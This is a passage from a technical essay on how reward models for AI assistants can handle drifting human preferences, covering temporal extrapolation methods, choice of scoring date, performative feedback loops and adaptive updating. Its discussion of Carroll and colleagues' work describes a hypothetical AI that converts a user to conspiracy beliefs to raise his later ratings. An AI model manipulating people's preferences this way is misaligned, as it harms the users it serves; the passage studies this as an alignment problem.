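A developer could apply the same idea to a reward model by letting $F$ be the score gap between the two answers, though no one appears to have tried this. Nasery and colleagues designed the method for models that developers retrain regularly and intended it only for the near future.

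Their other tests suggest that a time input can be enough when the drift is regular. In the most common benchmark, two crescent-shaped groups of points rotate by 18 degrees at each step, and the model has to classify each point by group. One step after the training data, a model without a time input misclassified 22.4% of points, and a model trained on the last period alone misclassified 14.9%. With a time input and activation functions that could change over time, ordinary training reduced the error to 4.1%. Gradient interpolation reduced it slightly further, to 3.5%. Carry-forward cannot explain the 4.1% error from ordinary training, since it is much lower than the error of the model trained on the last period alone.

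*Temporal Domain Generalization with Drift-Aware Dynamic Neural Networks* (Bai, Ling and Zhao, 2022) introduced DRAIN, which predicts the model's weights instead. A recurrent neural network processes the weights of a small model from each past period and generates the weights for the next period. On the rotating points, DRAIN's error was 3.2%, about the same as gradient interpolation's. On handwritten digits that rotated by 15 degrees a step, its error was 7.5%, compared with 18.6% for a date-blind model.

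DRAIN did worse than the date-blind model on one of the seven datasets, with an error of 38.3% against 33.8%. The task was to predict how popular online news articles would be, and Bai and colleagues note that the relationship between articles and their popularity barely changed over the two years covered. Preferences between AI answers may be more like the news data than like the rotating points, since Chen and colleagues found no overall trend in voters' choices in 2024.

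### Predicting further ahead

DRAIN predicts one step ahead. In *Continuous Temporal Domain Generalization*, Cai, Bai and colleagues (2024) tested it over a longer span, using 50 irregularly spaced periods and keeping the last 30% for testing. On the rotating points, DRAIN's error was 53.2%, worse than guessing, while a model that ignored dates had an error of 13.5%. The comparison puts DRAIN at a disadvantage because the researchers had it produce a single set of weights for all the test periods.

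Their own method, Koodos, had an error of 2.8%. It represents the model's weights in a simpler space, where a linear equation describes how they change, so it can calculate the weights for any date. It assumes that the relationship being learned changes smoothly. New instructions for annotators would break that assumption.

The rotating points also make this test easier than it looks. They turn 18 degrees per unit of time, completing a full turn every 20 units, and the training data covered about 35 units, so every angle in the test had already occurred in training. Koodos still had to predict when each angle would return, but it did not have to handle an angle it had never seen. Predicting a taste for hedging that falls steadily below its previous range would require handling values that never occurred in training.

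Koodos also became unreliable when Cai and colleagues extended its predictions another 35 units into the future, as the weights left the expected path. They fixed this by restricting the equation to periodic motion, after which performance held up over 85 units. The fix depended on knowing that the points rotate, whereas a developer of a reward model doesn't know whether a change in taste will reverse, level off or continue.

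*Koopman Operator Identification of Model Parameter Trajectories for Temporal Domain Generalization (KOMET)* (Hoover, James and colleagues, 2026) relied on such knowledge even more heavily. Its method reached an average accuracy of 98.1–100% over 100 future steps on six simulated tasks. But the method was given the cycle length in advance, trained on three full cycles of 100 steps, and tested on the fourth. The classifiers had only 17 or 27 parameters. For most tasks, reusing the weights from 100 steps earlier might have worked just as well.

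*FreKoo++* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer method, combines extrapolation with carry-forward. It divides the changes in a model's weights into lasting and short-lived patterns, then projects the lasting ones to the future date and holds the short-lived ones at their last observed value. This reduced the error on the long rotating-points test to 1.3%. On the news data, where DRAIN had failed, the error was 31.1%, a little lower than the date-blind 33.8%.

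For a reward model, this would mean extending a steady decline in the weight on hedging while holding a sudden change from the final month at its last value. But if that month's comparisons came from an unusual group of voters, their influence would then persist at every later date. Koren's default of zero for future days avoids this problem.

Yu and colleagues also derived a limit on the error in the lasting patterns. If none of the patterns grows over time, the error at date $t$ is at most

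$$\varepsilon_b + B\,(t - T)\,\varepsilon_\lambda$$

where $T$ is the last training date, $\varepsilon_b$ is the error in the patterns' size at that date, $\varepsilon_\lambda$ is the error in how fast they change, and $B$ is a limit on their size. The bound grows in proportion to the time since training. If a pattern does grow, the bound can rise exponentially. A straight line behaves like the first case. If the weight on hedging really falls by 0.3 a year and the model has learned 0.4, the forecast is off by 0.1 after one year and by 0.5 after five.

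The table compares the error rates, in per cent, with those of the two most important baselines. "Last period" is a model trained only on the final training period, a crude form of carry-forward. It is trained on less data than the other models, so good recency weighting could probably do better.

| Test | How the data changed | Date-blind | Last period | Extrapolating method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
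| Nasery and colleagues, rotating points | 18° a step, one step ahead | 22.4 | 14.9 | 3.5 |
| Bai and colleagues, rotating digits | 15° a step, one step ahead | 18.6 | 17.2 | 7.5 |
| Bai and colleagues, electricity demand | Seasonal, two weeks ahead | 23.0 | 25.8 | 12.7 |
| Bai and colleagues, news popularity | Hardly at all | 33.8 | 36.0 | 38.3 |
| Cai and colleagues, rotating points | 18° per unit, about 15 units ahead | 13.5 | 55.7 | 2.8 |
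| Cai and colleagues, yearbook portraits | Gradual, over decades | 8.6 | 11.3 | 6.6 |
| Yu and colleagues, yearbook portraits | Gradual, over decades | 8.6 | 11.3 | 5.4 |

The gains are largest on data where the researchers generated the drift themselves. On the yearbook portraits, they are two or three percentage points. The portraits changed with fashion and photography, which is the closest any of these datasets comes to a slow change in taste. But the sex of the person in a portrait is much easier to predict than which of two answers somebody will prefer. In the hedging example, even using the exact weight for 2026 gives an accuracy of only 59.9%.

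Most of these methods also work on models far smaller than a reward model. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (2026) tried them on pretrained language models with up to 8 billion parameters, changing only the small set of weights that LoRA adds. DRAIN and Koodos still ran out of memory on the two larger models, but LoTiC, the method the paper introduces, ran on both. With the 8-billion-parameter model, LoTiC had an error of 0.9% on the rotating points, compared with 21.8% for date-blind training and 12.7% for training on the last period. It also came first in nine of ten comparisons on real data.

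A backbone of the size used for reward models can therefore support extrapolation when the drift is regular and the labels contain little noise. A developer with less memory for training could keep the backbone fixed, train a separate final layer for each quarter, and predict only the next quarter's layer, which has a few thousand weights. The developer would still have to estimate each quarter's layer from noisy human choices, few of which would change as preferences drift.

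## Choosing the scoring date and when to collect new labels

A developer who trains an assistant with a date-conditioned reward model has to choose a scoring date. When training starts, the preference comparisons are already months old, and people may use the finished assistant for another year or more.

In the hedging example, the weight on hedging fell by 0.4 a year and reached zero in 2025. Suppose the developer trains the assistant in 2026 and expects people to use it mostly in 2027. She can choose the last training date, today's date or the expected deployment date. She can also choose the deployment date but damp the trend, so that each further year adds less than the one before:

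$$w_{T+h} = w_T + b\,(\phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^h)$$

Here $w_T$ is the weight in the last training period, $b$ is the yearly change, $h$ is the number of years ahead and $\phi$ is a number between 0 and 1. With $\phi = 0.5$, the weight on hedging never falls below −0.4.

The choice of date affects the assistant more than it affects the predictions. If the penalty for moving away from the starting assistant has strength $\beta$, the best assistant gives each answer its original probability times $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. The last column of the table assumes that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that the starting assistant hedges half the time.

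| Scoring date | Weight on hedging | Predicted share preferring the hedged answer | How often the trained assistant hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last training date, 2025 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Today, 2026 | −0.4 | 40% | 1.8% |
| Deployment, 2027 | −0.8 | 31% | 0.03% |
| Deployment, damped trend | −0.3 | 43% | 4.7% |

The damped forecast predicts that only 57% of people will prefer direct answers, yet the assistant trained on it gives them 95% of the time. Damping matters more when a preference is close to reversing. If the weight had been 0.3 in 2025, a straight-line forecast would put it at −0.1 in 2026 and a damped forecast would put it at 0.1. The assistant trained on the straight-line forecast would hedge 27% of the time, and the one trained on the damped forecast would hedge 73% of the time.

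The last training date is the sensible default for scoring. It is the right choice if the model predicts later comparisons no better with their true date than with the last training date. This may well be true of choices overall, since Chen and colleagues found no trend in them in 2024.

Scoring with today's date is justified if, at several cut-offs, using the true date improves predictions on comparisons made as long after the cut-off as today is after the model's training data. Scoring with the deployment date requires the same result over a longer interval. A test with a three-month gap and six scored months reaches only nine months past the training data, so it cannot justify a forecast two years ahead.

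A damped trend is appropriate if preferences moved in the predicted direction but by less than predicted. If the model predicted yearly changes of −0.4 at earlier cut-offs and the measured changes averaged −0.2, then $\phi = 0.5$ fits the first year, but the second year has to be tested separately.

### Whose preferences the date selects

Accurately forecasting people's future preferences does not give a developer grounds to satisfy them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, by Carroll, Foote and colleagues, gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to order fast food. Even if the assistant had predicted the second request, it would still be unclear which of the two to follow.

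Carroll and colleagues study such cases with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states $s$, actions $a$, a rule for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The dynamic version adds $\theta$, which stands for everything about a person that affects her judgments, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's action can change both the state and the person:

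$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t), \qquad R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

In their simplest example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100, but seeing them makes him a believer, and he then rates them at +100. An AI that maximises Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has at least three steps, because the later ratings outweigh the first. An AI that maximises his original ratings will leave him alone. But if Bob starts as a believer, maximising his original ratings keeps him a believer, even if he later changes his mind.

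Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for an AI in this setting:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Ignores objections from earlier selves |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy later |
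| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still influence them |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves her path unchanged | Often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, looking one step ahead | Makes the AI less capable, and still allows influence such as clickbait |
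| Privileged reward | One version of the person, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version she could become, each of which must do at least as well as without the AI | May allow only inaction |

Even though Carroll and colleagues assume full knowledge of how people's preferences respond to the AI, each objective leads to unwanted influence or excessive caution in at least some cases. We also can't tell from the mathematics which influence is acceptable, because a different story with the same numbers can make the influence seem desirable.

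Son and colleagues say their method, which targets the present, resembles two of these objectives. It is like privileged reward because it treats present preferences as the most important, and like initial reward because future users will get an assistant aligned with past preferences.

Scoring with a future date seems closest to natural shifts reward, since it is meant to predict what people will come to want. But the comparisons usually come from people who already use AI assistants, so any trend in them may include the assistants' influence. The forecast may therefore differ from what people would have come to want on their own.

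Forecasting preferences may still be reasonable in some cases. Scoring every answer as of 2025 favours the people who rated answers in 2025 over those who will use the assistant in 2027. Any fixed date favours someone, and an older date is no more neutral than a later one. But real people have already expressed the 2025 preferences, so a developer can check them, while nobody has yet expressed those of 2027. That seems a good reason to require more evidence for a forecast, particularly for preferences that an assistant could easily change. Scoring answers by a predicted taste for flattery could do a lot of harm, whereas a wrong guess about bold text does little.

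### When the forecast shapes the labels

Experiments show that using an AI can change what people want from it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked participants whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, then randomly assigned them to one. Five minutes with the AI made people more willing to choose an AI next time, whether or not they had chosen it at first. In a separate 28-day study of 981 people, daily conversations shifted preferences from humans towards AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

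Exposure can also make something less attractive. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had 2,028 British adults talk to an AI every weekday for four weeks. They had adjusted some versions of the AI to seek a personal relationship with the user and others to avoid one. In the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Helpfulness ratings showed no such change. A reward model trained on first impressions would therefore overestimate how much regular users enjoy this behaviour.

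These studies measured whom people wanted to talk to and how they rated whole conversations, not choices between two answers. A change in beliefs could affect those choices too. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found that changing what raters believed a simulated self-driving car could do affected which of two videos they preferred.

*Performative Prediction* (2020) introduced the term performative for predictions that change what they predict. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, use a simple version in which the outcome is the sum of a part that the prediction doesn't affect and a multiple of the prediction. For the weight on hedging, this becomes

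$$w_{\text{measured}} = w_{\text{natural}} + \alpha\, w_{\text{projected}}$$

Suppose the weight in 2026 would be −0.1 if the new assistant had no effect on people, and $\alpha$ is 0.75. The developer projects −0.4 and trains the assistant accordingly. Users see almost nothing but direct answers and get used to them. The weight fitted to the next round of labels is then −0.1 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.4, so her forecast looks exactly right. If she had instead carried forward the 2025 weight of zero, the new labels would have given −0.1, and that forecast would have looked nearly right.

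Economists have long known about such self-confirming forecasts. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) recounts how Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, argued that a forecast can equal the outcome it causes if outcomes respond continuously to forecasts. A forecast can also defeat itself, as when drivers avoid a road because of a traffic warning. If people tire of a style, $\alpha$ might be negative. With $\alpha = -0.75$, projecting a weight of −0.4 produces a measured weight of 0.2, and 55% of people prefer the hedged answer.

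The assistant's answers also affect which comparisons people make. Two independently written answers to a prompt differ in hedging 50% of the time if the assistant hedges half the time, but only 3.5% of the time if it hedges 1.8% of the time. If raters began to prefer hedging again, the change would be hard to notice in the second case because they would rarely have a hedged answer to choose.

### Data that could reveal the loop

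Testing on later comparisons can't reveal this problem if all the raters have used the same assistant. Every rater's exposure then changes on the same date, so the developer can't separate the effect of that exposure from a change that would have happened anyway. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that even recording the predictions is not enough in general to estimate their effect when a fixed rule produces them. If the predictions include some randomness, the developer can estimate the effect from the records. The proof assumes that predictions don't change the inputs, but a new assistant may also change what people ask.

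The developer could therefore train two assistants, one with the last training date and one with a projected date, and assign users to them at random. Months later, both groups would judge the same saved pairs of answers. In the example, 47.5% of the first group and 40% of the second would prefer the hedged answer. Detecting this difference with 80% power takes about 700 people per group if each person judges one pair. If both groups' preferences had changed equally since their earlier judgments, the developer would have no evidence that the projection caused the change.

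Kirk and colleagues recruited people who talked to the AI every weekday and 1,506 others who had one conversation and returned a month later. A reward-model developer could likewise compare regular users with people who had little contact with the assistant. She should record which version of the assistant each rater used, for how long, and which scoring date she used to train that version.

Existing logs provide weaker evidence. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) examined 837,989 conversations from a site that gave free access to ChatGPT models. They tested whether the trend in the diversity of users' ideas changed suddenly when a new model version replaced an old one. On their main measure, which covered ideas about morality, politics and religion, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test. When they followed the most active users individually,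 all six versions of the analysis gave results in the same direction, but only two were statistically significant. They could not explain the drops and called for randomised trials. They measured what people wrote rather than which answers people preferred.

Their theory shows how a loop could sustain itself. An AI learns from $N-1$ users with trust $\lambda_1$, and each user learns from the AI with trust $\lambda_2$. Each side treats the other's view as independent evidence, so the group counts the same evidence repeatedly. If $(N-1)\lambda_1\lambda_2$ exceeds 1, the group settles on a false belief. With 100 users, trust levels just above 0.1 are enough. The result concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value, and a taste for hedging has no true value. But a reward model makes the same mistake if it treats its own influence as independent evidence.

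### Updating instead of forecasting

Collecting new labels often helps more than building a more elaborate forecast. In the hedging example, 200 new pairs would give a more precise estimate of the weight than a forecast based on 200 pairs from each of the three earlier years, even if the trend continues. The developer can add the new pairs to the old comparisons and continue training. Dhingra and colleagues did this with dated news articles and used little compute, but nobody has shown the same saving for a reward model.

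How often she needs new labels depends on how fast preferences change. Suppose she can accept an error of 0.2 in the weight on hedging, which is about five percentage points when opinion is evenly divided. If the weight can move by 0.4 a year, she needs labels every six months. She may still need a short forecast for the time between the newest labels and deployment.

Regular updating does not remove the feedback loop. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that a model retrained on the changed data soon faces the same problem. Carroll and colleagues note that people whose preferences an AI has locked in may repeat those preferences when asked.

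A developer could also include recent comparisons in the reward model's input. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* tested this on people whose preferences differed from those in the training data. On simulated choices, a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model was 92.5% accurate for familiar kinds of preferences but only 69.4% for unfamiliar ones. When the examples also included how long each choice took, accuracy on unfamiliar preferences rose to 87.5%, because people tend to choose faster when their preference is stronger.

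The improvement was smaller with real people. In an experiment with 42 participants, each option offered two foods, and participants received one at random from the option they chose. With 16 example choices from people outside the training set, accuracy was 63.1% without response times and 70.5% with them. The experiment did not test drift because it used new people rather than the same people at a later date.

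The paper's proof that choices alone are not enough covers only a simplified one-layer transformer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, ordinary logistic regression can recover the feature weights from enough varied choices. Learning from choices alone is still difficult in practice, but response times may not solve this for AI answers, because a long answer takes longer to read whatever the rater thinks of it.

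When only some preferences change, a developer would like to forget only the outdated ones. *PEARL* attempts this with a small reward model that chooses one of four answers for a user and then learns from the user's rating. The model tracks how uncertain it is about each combination of user and answer features. Whenever a rating surprises it more than usual for that user, it increases its uncertainty along the features involved:

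$$A^{-1} \leftarrow A^{-1} + \eta\,(r - \hat r)^2\, g\,g^{\top}$$

Here $A^{-1}$ represents the model's uncertainty, $g$ represents the user and the chosen answer, $r$ and $\hat r$ are the actual and predicted ratings, and $\eta$ sets the size of the increase. The model then tries more answers with those features, while its uncertainty about the rest stays the same.

The test used ratings from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The drift was simulated. After initial training, the researchers turned the ratings of some users upside down, so that their favourite answers became their least favourite. The table gives the average rating of the chosen answers, on a scale from 0 to 1:

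| Share of users whose ratings changed | PEARL | Updating without exploration | No updating | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.631 | 0.604 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.601 | 0.541 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.621 | 0.480 | 0.537 |

With half the users changed, most of the benefit came from ordinary updating, which raised the average by 0.060. Trying out more answers added 0.015, and selective forgetting added another 0.025. The best sliding window reached only 0.560. A very mild discount on old data did about as well as no forgetting, so the result is stronger evidence against aggressive forgetting than against all recency weighting. When nobody's ratings changed, PEARL scored 0.681 and ordinary updating scored 0.684.

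Real preferences rarely reverse completely, so the simulation probably exaggerates the harm from an outdated model. PEARL also requires developers to recognise returning users and collect a rating after each answer, which many cannot do.

PEARL leaves the language models unchanged and only selects among their answers. A developer could use a date-conditioned reward model in the same way, by having the assistant write several answers and showing the one with the highest score for the current date. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) argues that training preferences into a model works well when the objective is stable but can make the model less capable when the objective changes, which supports keeping selection separate when preferences drift. The developer could then change the scoring date without retraining the assistant, but the assistant would have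 to write several answers to every prompt.
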